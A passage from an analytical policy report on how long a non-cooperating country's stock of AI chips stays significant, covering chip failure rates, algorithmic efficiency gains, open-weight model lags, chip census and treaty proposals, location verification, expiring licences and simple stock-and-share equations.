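chips a year earlier. The holdout has fewer chips and can do 2.7 times as much with them.

Ten percent is a high loss rate for a well-maintained fleet. With Tadepalli's 2.5-fold gain and chip losses of 1–4%, the holdout could do about 2.4 or 2.5 times as much after a year. Even with a 1.5-fold gain, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, it would have to lose about a third of its chips every year to cancel out the improvement.

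Tuning software for old chips adds to these gains, and has already made the A100 perhaps two or three times as fast as it was at launch. Much larger claimed gains are usually measured against bad code. In one test, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 spent over 12 hours improving a program that ran a small model on a Mac, and raised its output from about 15 tokens a second to 193. But *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that the result was only about 20% faster than a popular existing program on the same machine. Tuning is also limited by the chip's peak speed, while gains from better algorithms are not. If a job already uses 40% of that speed, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

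### The access effect and the performance effect

Everyone else can use better algorithms as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two results of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which helps those who were already ahead. In their model, performance is

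*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better hardware improves *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized developer and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the mid-sized developer, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has newer capabilities that the other two lack.

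A holdout that can't buy chips gets only the improvements in *f*ₐ. If *f*ₐ grows 2.5-fold a year, a training run that now needs ten times the holdout's entire stock would come within reach in about two and a half years. World capacity is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by then the rest of the world would have ten times as many H100-equivalents and could do 100 times as much with them. The holdout could match today's largest runs by then, but it would be further behind the largest runs of that time than it is behind today's.

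The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large investors have increased their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret, which widens the gap. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. But companies that release their models let others use them without paying to train their own. The gap can also close if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits.

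Nobody seems to have tested the two effects directly, but later evidence mostly fits them. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have followed four to 14 months later. *The Price of Progress* found that in November 2025 downloadable models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models held most of the top scores. This evidence doesn't isolate the two effects, because Chinese developers also learned from American models.

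Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious complication in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without various innovations and found that most of the changes saved less than half the computation in every setting they tried. But the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, saved more the larger the model. They extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and found that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured logarithmically. By Tadepalli's account, the gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year.

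If future progress also depends on using ever more computation, a fixed stock of chips will gain much less than 2.5-fold a year. In the worst case, better algorithms would add 9% a year while 4% of the chips were lost, so what the stock can do would grow by only about 5% a year. This estimate seems too pessimistic, because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from tiny experiments that did not test improvements in data or in later stages of training. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over a recent year in which training computation grew little.

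A holdout with 100,000 H100s could train models at large scale. Running the chips for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably just over 10²⁶. Methods that work best at that scale would therefore work for this holdout, though a country with 1,000 chips would get less from them.

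### Models that only need to be run

A holdout can skip training by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers (weights) that define it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag by the age of the best closed model with the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

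American companies also publish models of this kind. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best available model. So a country under a chip embargo could copy, legally or illegally, an American model about that far behind, unless the coalition also stopped companies from publishing weights.

Old chips can run smaller open-weight models in large volumes. Ornn's costs for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and recent rents imply that an A100 at full use produces very roughly 10 million tokens an hour, so a thousand A100s could produce about 10 billion. The model suits old chips because it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Ergo is harder to run because it has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, it is too large for a server with eight H100s, so the owner would have to split it between servers or store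 it at lower precision.

### Three months behind in models, two years behind in chips

The United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China at the end of 2025. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, it had passed China's end-of-2025 level about two years earlier, so the 93 days do not measure how far Chinese companies are behind in computing power.

A country's models can be much closer to the frontier than its chips are, because training a model takes only part of the national stock. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and can learn from American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. It argues that they are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders, since experiments need chips too. Copying published methods helps, but the leaders copy them as well.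 Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps most. It probably reduces the computation needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

Distillation also needs continued access to the leaders' models. If a coalition could stop Chinese companies from querying closed models, it might widen the lag without affecting any chips. The leading companies could also widen it by keeping their best models private, and Raschka notes that they may already have reached these scores internally before release.

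The lag also depends on the test and on the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 because no better open-weight model had come out. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds lags of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The shorter lags may therefore partly reflect tuning to familiar questions.

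None of these figures measures how many people or AI agents a country can serve. Two countries could run the same downloaded model, but one could have enough chips to run a hundred times as many copies as the other.

### Gains that need newer hardware

Some efficiency gains do little for older chips. An H100 can store a model at 4 bits but must convert the numbers to a wider format before calculating with them, so it saves memory but doesn't reach the speed of a B300. A100s lack both 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Very large mixture-of-experts models also lose some of their savings when tokens pass between experts over the slower network that connects old servers.

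The price-based estimates may count a little of this hardware progress as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Using the 1.49 from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* instead would lower the algorithmic gain on science questions from 3.2-fold to about 2.8-fold a year, still above Tadepalli's pooled figure.

Other progress comes from spending more on each answer. The cost of running the best models on tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. They associate roughly half the progress on the science test with this higher spending. Even if a holdout with fixed capacity followed the leaders' methods exactly, it might be able to ask fewer such questions each year.

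### Fixed harms and stronger defenders

People disagree about whether falling further behind makes a holdout less dangerous. One side argues that some harms require only a fixed level of capability. If a model is good enough to help someone build a biological weapon, it stays good enough after better models appear, and each year the same chips can train or run more copies of it. Specialised models can need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, which a single H100 at 40% of peak speed could do in three days. They worry that similar biological design tools could help people make weapons.

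Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at costs of around $1,000. That would rent an H100 for about two weeks, and any holdout has enough chips for that much computing.

The reply is that the leading states will have stronger models and many more copies of them, and can use both for defence. These models could find and repair software flaws before weaker ones exploit them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips with built-in enforcement, similarly argue that the most powerful models are likely to be the main threat to international security. They think small amounts of computing outside the rules would probably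 not stop a system from governing those models, but that large stockpiles are a danger.

This reply depends on defenders acting within the few months before others catch up, and on a better model helping them, and neither is certain. A stronger model might have found the Firefox flaws sooner, but it would not have protected users still waiting for the update. Biology looks worse for the defence, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. The defenders' advantage is more convincing in contests where both sides improve together, such as scanning networks for intruders.

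The fixed-capability argument also assumes that a lack of chips is the attacker's main constraint. If a harmful task needs only ten chips, the attacker can probably get them almost anywhere, including inside the coalition, so a holdout's stock adds little danger. The stock matters most for tasks that need thousands of chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a task that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 1,000 in five years and ten in another five. For such a task, screening customers in the holdout would be most useful while the holdout has enough chips and an ordinary criminal group does not.

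## Proposals for bringing existing chips under the rules

If a coalition refuses to sell new chips to a holdout, the holdout still has its existing ones, most of which should still work in the early 2030s. Several proposals deal with these chips by counting them, moving them, swapping them or fitting them with new controls. Most of these proposals need help from the holdout, which by definition has declined to follow the rules.

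| Method | Time needed | Consent needed from the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Census from sales records | Weeks for a rough count | None, though a full list needs its help |
| Moving chips to declared sites | 120 days in one draft treaty | Yes, including inspectors on its territory |
| Buyback or exchange | Depends on how many new chips suppliers can spare | Yes, from owners and probably the government |
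| Retrofitted hardware | Roughly three to seven years | Yes, with access to every server |
| Location software | Available now for Nvidia's newest chips | Yes, from each operator |
| Licences that expire | Several years, and mainly for new chips | Only at the time of purchase |

### Counting chips from sales records

A coalition can start a census without a holdout's permission, because Nvidia and its distributors have records of what they shipped and who bought it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Governments would determine where the chips are on a starting date and monitor them from then on. The supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to add each new chip to the census as it leaves the factory.

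Sales records would cover only part of China's stock of AI chips well. They would account for the fifth that Nvidia sold there officially. About another third was smuggled, and for those chips the records show the first buyer but not where the chips went next. The sales records of Huawei and other Chinese designers are in China.

Intelligence agencies could fill some of the gaps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Aarne and Petrie propose a census and a partial recall of existing chips. An incomplete count may be good enough for them, because their main worry is large stockpiles.

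### A draft treaty with a 120-day deadline

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed rules for existing chips as part of a draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and some AI research, to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty aims to do much more than customer screening, but a screening agreement could use its chip rules.

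The rules apply to any group of connected chips with more memory than 16 H100s, or more computing power at 16-bit precision. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The limit also fits the treaty's training rules, which require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second.

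A fixed limit would give less protection as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would struggle to find clusters that small, which is one reason the treaty also restricts research.

Each member would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register. The register would list each site's chips by type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and the member would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to transfer chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have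 to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but concede moving the chips could take longer if the declared sites need more space. They suggest a treaty could start with the largest data centres, though a staged timetable would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

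A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell its parts without permission. The register would therefore not shrink merely because an owner reported failures. The rule would also end the unsupervised stripping of servers for parts, which a fleet under embargo would depend on. Members could do without this source of parts because the treaty presumes approval for sales of new chips to them.

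The treaty would also let its governing council cap the production of AI chips at a level high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. To set the cap, the council would need a realistic loss rate. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, which is about right for how long chips stay at the frontier but much too short for how long they physically last. If the council assumed a four-year life, it would allow replacements for 25% of the stock each year, although only 1–4% would break. Stocks would then grow by more than 20% a year, unless owners had to hand in an old chip for every new one.

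### What the treaty would do about non-members

Only members have to register and move chips. Under the treaty, members deny sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members by default, and restrict sales of many other advanced chips to them. The treaty declares that only members may own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. It also encourages, but does not require, members to look for dangerous AI projects in other countries.

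A non-member could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues say that members could also withdraw this access if necessary. They see the right to have and make chips without intervention by other states as a reason to join.

A country that already had 100,000 H100s and stayed out of the treaty would therefore keep them, at least at first. Members could apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project heading towards superintelligence. The treaty thus ultimately relies on coercion to deal with these chips, and much of that coercion has nothing to do with chip supply. The best way for the treaty to reduce the problem is to have fewer countries stay out. With China as a founding member, the chips outside the treaty would be some part of the 18% of world capacity that is in neither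 China nor the United States.

Scher and colleagues also argue that old chips are worth pursuing even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is convincing for harms that need a fixed amount of computing, but less so for the risk that a holdout will match the leading developers.

### Buying chips back or exchanging them

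Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather domestic chips using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. A coalition has no such power in a holdout country, so it would have to make chip owners there an attractive offer.

Buying existing chips for cash would work badly while the coalition was also refusing to sell new ones, because owners could not replace what they sold. The refusal would also raise the price. In October 2026, an H200 cost about $105,000 on China's unofficial market, based on what buyers paid for eight-chip servers.

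Exchanging existing chips for new ones is more promising. In 8-bit computing speed, 40,000 B200s match 100,000 H100s. At $50,000 each, including a share of the server, the B200s would cost $2 billion. The rated power of the owner's accelerators would fall from 70 megawatts to 48. Exchanging all 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025 would take 800,000 B200s and cost $40 billion. Those B200s would equal only about 7% of the computing capacity that the world probably added in 2026.

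The coalition would gain nothing from an exchange unless the new chips came with obligations or controls that the old ones lacked. It would also have to make sure that the old chips left the country or were certified as destroyed. Otherwise, the exchange would double the holdout's computing power. A partial recall like the one Aarne and Petrie propose could focus on the largest clusters, where inspectors can most easily check that the old chips are gone.

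### Retrofitting secure hardware

Engineers could instead add a secure processor to each existing server. In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, this processor works alongside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with what the owner says the chip was doing. It can also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

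Scher and colleagues are more cautious about mechanisms that have to withstand a capable government. They cite a 2024 estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, and say they saw no significant progress in the following year. They hope that retrofitting existing chips would then take one or two years, if governments had already located the chips. Waiting for new secure chips instead might take four years.

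On those figures, if serious development began in January 2027, retrofits would be complete between 2030 and 2034, and secure new chips would be widespread between 2033 and 2036. Most of the accelerators that China obtained in 2024 and 2025 should still be working when the retrofits arrive, so retrofitting them would still have some value. But it could not be done quietly or remotely, because someone would have to open every server, and a holdout with 100,000 accelerators has about 12,500 servers.

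Until such hardware exists, inspectors can do much of the job. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. For customer screening, inspectors could also ask for the operator's customer records, which secure hardware alone would not supply.

### Nvidia's location software

Some chips can already report roughly where they are. A chip exchanges signals with trusted servers at known places, and the time each signal takes limits how far away the chip can be. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not always enough to tell two nearby data centres apart.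 Location checks also don't show who is using the chip, so they are more useful for preventing smuggling than for screening customers.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool, introduced in 2025, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by late 2025, so the tool covers at most a little over 1% of them.

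Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, did not list the chip models covered and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. It also cites a report that the tool relies on signed self-reporting that works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin generation. If so, the tool would be of limited use for Hopper chips, which make up most of the Nvidia chips in China, even if their owners agreed to install it.

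### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chip location checks. As introduced in May 2025, it covered export-controlled chips and would have required exporters to report any that were diverted, according to Executive Gov (2025). The current draft would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

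The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require its own location tool, which makes his account easier to believe.

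At the start of December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. The White House had opposed it in August, Semafor reported, but on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders were about to release the text.

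The bill would also take time to have an effect. One version of the text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a government assessment of which mechanisms might work. The bill concerns chips that American companies ship abroad, so it would probably do little about chips that left before the requirements took effect.

### Licences that expire

Expiring licences are a version of the remote enforcement in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Each chip would need a signed permission with an end date to run at full speed, and a supplier could put pressure on a country by declining to renew it.

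Requiring owners to renew licences regularly would extend suppliers' leverage to chips already in use. If licences lasted 90 days, refusing to renew them could stop all of a holdout's chips within three months, instead of removing 1–4% of them a year.

But expiring licences are mostly a proposal for future sales, because today's chips lack the feature and their owners would have little reason to let anyone add it. If every chip sold from the start of 2028 had an expiring licence, and world capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unlicensed chips would make up 40% of world capacity at the end of 2028 and 16% a year later. They would still make up all of the capacity in a holdout country that had bought no chips since 2027. So licences would help a coalition keep its present customers inside the rules, but would not bring in a country that had already stocked up. Announcing them in advance would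 also give buyers a reason to order as many unlicensed chips as possible before the deadline.

Buyers object that a foreign government could shut down their computers during an unrelated dispute. Even a buyer who trusts the supplier has to worry that an attacker could take over the licensing system or that the system could fail. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued publicly against adding them.

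A supplier could answer some of these objections by sharing control. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as one possible way to enforce their treaty, whose governing council could not act unless the United States and China agreed. That requirement would protect those two countries from each other but would not reassure a country with no seat on the council.

### Exchanging new chips for registration

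The remaining option is a bargain in which the coalition sells new chips to a holdout that registers its old ones and screens the customers who use them. Nvidia already makes similar demands of cloud companies. According to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), it now wants lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. At least one seller seems willing to accept such conditions. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, complained about another layer of compliance for honest buyers but said the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

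Governments have more to weigh up than a reseller does. Let *K* be the holdout's existing stock and *N* the new chips on offer, both in H100-equivalents. Let *s* be what each new chip is worth to the holdout, beyond its price and beyond what the holdout could get from smugglers, domestic factories or foreign clouds. Let *c* be what the rules cost the holdout per chip, in lost customers, lost secrecy and paperwork. The holdout gains from the bargain if

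*s* × *N* > *c* × (*K* + *N*), or *N* ÷ *K* > *c* ÷ (*s* − *c*).

If *s* is no greater than *c*, no offer is large enough. The values in this table are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the country:

| Type of holdout | *s* | *c* | Smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other sources of chips, ordinary customers | $20,000 | $2,000 | 11% of its existing stock |
| Good access to smuggled or domestic chips | $5,000 | $2,000 | 67% |
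| Compute haven that profits from unscreened customers | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% |

A newcomer that has 1,000 chips and is offered 50,000 would accept in all three cases. China would be much harder to persuade. In the table's middle row, it would want at least 1.3 million H100-equivalents in return for registering its 2 million. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s also suggests that it places little value on American chips or sees depending on them as a serious drawback.

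The United States may soon have less to offer as well. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott agreed to attach to the same defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the act passes, an American negotiator could not promise China the chips it would most want in exchange.

Smuggled chips are a further obstacle, since owners will not register them if doing so exposes them to punishment. In China, a register without an amnesty would therefore miss many chips. An amnesty would reward people who broke the rules and might encourage others to break them. Still, American regulators have already done something similar by letting some overseas data centres keep using chips that had arrived without a valid licence.

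The coalition would also have to make the bargain last, because it can't take back ordinary chips once it has delivered them. It could spread deliveries over several years and release each batch only after inspectors had checked the register. That would give it strong leverage over a country that wants to keep its share of world computing power. While world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, such a country must add 150% of its existing stock every year, which is more than enough to justify the rules in every row of the table. A government that only wants to keep its present chips running needs to replace 1–4% of them a year. It can probably find that many without the coalition, so it has little reason to register anything.

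## Calculating how long the gap lasts

A holdout that turns down every bargain keeps its existing chips outside the rules. How long those chips matter depends on how fast they leave service, the holdout gets new ones, the rest of the world adds its own, and algorithms improve. A few short equations combine these rates, and the result differs greatly depending on whether we measure the number of working chips, their share of world capacity, or what they can do.

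### Working chips

As before, *K* is the holdout's installed stock (here in H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision), *I* is the yearly inflow and *d* is the loss rate. At any moment, the stock is changing at a yearly rate of

*I* − *d* × *K*.

The loss rate multiplies the stock, so a large stock loses more chips a year than a small one. If losses are greater than the inflow, the stock shrinks, and the yearly losses shrink with it until they equal the inflow. If the inflow is greater, the stock grows until losses catch up. Either way, the stock settles where *I* = *d* × *K*, which is at *K* = *I* ÷ *d*. On the way there it follows

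*K*(*t*) = *I* ÷ *d* + (*K*(0) − *I* ÷ *d*) × e^(−*dt*).

Take a hypothetical holdout with 1 million H100-equivalents, about 2% of the probable world total at the end of 2026. With no inflow, the time until only 100,000 are left is ln 10 ÷ *d*, or about 2.3 ÷ *d*. That is 77 years at a loss rate of 3% and 11.5 years at 20%. (These are continuous rates. If exactly 20% of the remaining chips disappeared at the end of each year, it would take 10.3 years.)

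The 3% rate is within the 1–4% that seems likely for permanent failures. It also fits an anecdote Goedecke relays about an academic cluster where fewer than 20% of GPUs failed in six years, or less than 4% a year. The 20% rate corresponds to an average life of five years, within the three to six years Epoch AI considers typical. But it is probably too high for a holdout, whose owners have little reason to retire working chips.

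*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, uses the same stock equation with a loss rate of 30%. It cites the study of GPU lifetimes on the Titan supercomputer, where first failures averaged about 4% a year and losses peaked at a yearly rate of 23%. The 30% is meant to include obsolescence as well as breakdowns. Including obsolescence may be reasonable for estimating how much companies will invest, but it would be a mistake here. A faster chip in Texas reduces a holdout's share of the world total without slowing down the holdout's H100s, and the world's growth rate already accounts for that reduction.

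Now suppose the holdout gets 200,000 H100-equivalents a year from smugglers or its own factories. At a 20% loss rate, it also loses 200,000 a year, so its stock stays at 1 million. At a 3% loss rate, its stock would grow to only 1.8 million after five years and eventually level off at 6.7 million, although it would take decades to get close to that level.

Without coalition sales, China's inflow could be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. Even half that inflow would sustain a stock of 2.75 million, more than China had at the end of 2025, if 20% of the stock were lost each year.

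### Share of world capacity

If the rest of the world's capacity grows at a continuous rate *g* while the holdout's stock shrinks at *d*, the ratio between them falls at *g* + *d*. For a small holdout this ratio is nearly the same as its share of the world total, so its share falls tenfold in

ln 10 ÷ (*g* + *d*) years.

If the world's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, *g* is 1.19, and the tenfold fall takes 1.9 years at a 3% loss rate and 1.7 years at 20%. At the more recent growth rate of 2.5-fold, the fall takes 2.4 and 2.1 years, respectively. The loss rate hardly matters because it is much smaller than *g*. Epoch AI left depreciation out of its 3.3-fold estimate for the same reason, calling the effect negligible.

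According to SpaceDaily, critics including Michael Burry think chips realistically last two or three years. An average life of two years means a loss rate of 50% a year, which would cut the holdout's share to a tenth in 1.6 years instead of 2.4. So people who disagree strongly about how long chips last should still roughly agree about how fast a holdout falls behind, as long as the rest of the world keeps buying at the present pace.

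Chip life matters more if growth slows. If growth is 1.3-fold a year, *g* is only 0.26, and a tenfold fall takes 7.9 years at a 3% annual loss rate and 5.0 years at 20%.

The result also depends on how one defines capacity. Epoch AI found 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. At that rate, the share held by a fixed stock of chips would fall to a tenth of its initial level in about a year and a half.

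### What the stock can do

Better algorithms counteract the decline in the stock. If they reduce the computation needed for a given result at a continuous rate *a*, then with no new chips arriving, the amount of work the stock can do changes at a rate of *a* − *d*.

*GATE* gives a more general form of the same result. In *GATE*, software improvements raise the value of every existing chip, while hardware improvements affect only new chips. With no new investment, the total value of existing chips therefore grows at the rate of software growth minus the loss rate.

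If efficiency triples every year, *a* is 1.10. The holdout could do 2.9 times as much after one year at a 3% loss rate, and 2.5 times as much at 20%. It would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to cancel out the improvement. *GATE* cites older studies in which the computation needed for a given result halved every nine to 16 months, equivalent to gains of 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year. The holdout would have to lose 60% of its chips a year to cancel out the fastest of those gains, or 41% to cancel out the slowest.

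The exception is the pessimistic estimate that algorithms improve only 9% a year for users whose computing power isn't growing. Physical chip life would then matter a great deal, because what the stock can do would rise by 6% a year at a 3% loss rate but fall by 11% a year at a 20% loss rate.

If each year world capacity grows 2.5-fold, algorithms improve threefold and 3% of chips are lost, the holdout's share of world capacity falls to a tenth in 2.4 years. By then, its remaining chips can do about 13 times as much as its stock could when the coalition stopped selling. The rest of the world benefits from the same algorithms, so the rate of algorithmic improvement, *a*, cancels out, and the holdout still falls behind at a rate of *g* + *d*.

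### If the coalition caps its own chips

The share calculation assumes that the coalition keeps adding chips. It might not under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would let a governing council cap chip production.

If the coalition only replaces chips that break, its total stays constant, so *g* is zero and the holdout's share falls only as fast as its own chips fail. At a 3% loss rate, a tenfold fall would take 77 years instead of 2.4. If the coalition did not replace its broken chips either, both stocks would shrink at the same rate and the holdout's share would stay constant.

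The holdout would gain on the coalition if it had any substantial inflow of chips. If it began with 1 million H100-equivalents against the coalition's 49 million, and each year added 200,000 and lost 3% of its stock, its share of the total would rise from 2% to 3.5% in five years.

The treaty's limits on research could help the holdout further. If members stopped improving their algorithms and the holdout did not, *a* would no longer cancel out. If the holdout improved its algorithms only 1.5-fold and lost 3% of its chips each year, it would take about six years to close a tenfold gap in what its chips could do. A country that can no longer copy the leaders' published work may not improve even that fast, but the gap would narrow at any rate of improvement above about 3% a year.

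A coalition planning a cap should try to bring a holdout's old chips under the rules before the cap takes effect, because new chips are worth less to the holdout once its rivals have stopped adding them.

The table gives results for the hypothetical holdout with 1 million H100-equivalents. They are illustrations of how the rates combine, not forecasts.

| Result | Assumption | 3% lost a year | 20% lost a year |
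|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a tenth of the chips remain | No inflow | 77 years | 11.5 years |
| Level at which the stock settles | Inflow of 200,000 a year | 6.7 million | 1 million |
| Time until share of world capacity falls tenfold, with no inflow | World grows 3.3-fold a year | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| | World grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| | World grows 1.3-fold a year | 7.9 years | 5.0 years |
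| | Coalition keeps its total constant | 77 years | 11.5 years |
| Yearly change in what the stock can do, with no inflow | Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2.9-fold rise | 2.5-fold rise |
| | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold rise | 1.2-fold rise |

### Growth that slows down

These rates are unlikely to stay constant for long. World growth of 2.5-fold a year is the most doubtful, because it would bring the total to around 460 million H100-equivalents by the first half of 2029, when the holdout's share would have fallen tenfold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the 15 million in existence in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. At the same power per unit, 460 million would need about 300 gigawatts, or 150 if chips did twice as much work per watt by then. Power companies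 may not be able to connect that much in time.

Suppose instead that the chips added each year draw no more power in total than those added in 2026, and do 24% more work per watt each year. The holdout's share would then fall tenfold in 5.7 years at a 3% loss rate and 3.7 years at 20%, which is about twice as long as under the previous assumption.

Algorithmic progress could also slow as researchers run out of improvements to find. *GATE* allows for this by setting a maximum efficiency and making the rate of progress proportional to the remaining distance, measured logarithmically. If the maximum were 1,000 times today's efficiency (an invented figure) and progress started at threefold a year, the rate would halve after about four years. The stock's effective computing power would peak after 11 years at a 20% loss rate, or 23 years at 3%, and then decline as chips kept failing, which is too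 late to help a coalition that wants results this decade.

### Chips that wear out together

The loss rate is unlikely to stay constant as chips age. Titan's memory failures came in two waves, one at around three and a half years and another later, so Min and colleagues had to combine two distributions to describe them. They left out the GPUs installed in Titan from 2016 onwards because these had a different pattern of failure. Since the pattern differed between batches in the same machine, it is even less likely to hold for H100s.

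Suppose a stock of new chips loses 1% a year for four years and 20% a year after that. Half the chips are gone after about seven years, and a tenth remain after 15. At a constant loss of 3% a year, it would take 77 years to fall to a tenth.

Wear hardly affects the share calculation. With world capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, this stock's share of it falls to a tenth of its initial level in two and a half years, before the chips begin to wear out.

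A holdout could also lose many chips at once if a part they all need failed and nobody could supply another. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that Titan needed three rounds of machine-wide repairs in its nearly seven years, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. A holdout would have to organise such repairs without the manufacturer.

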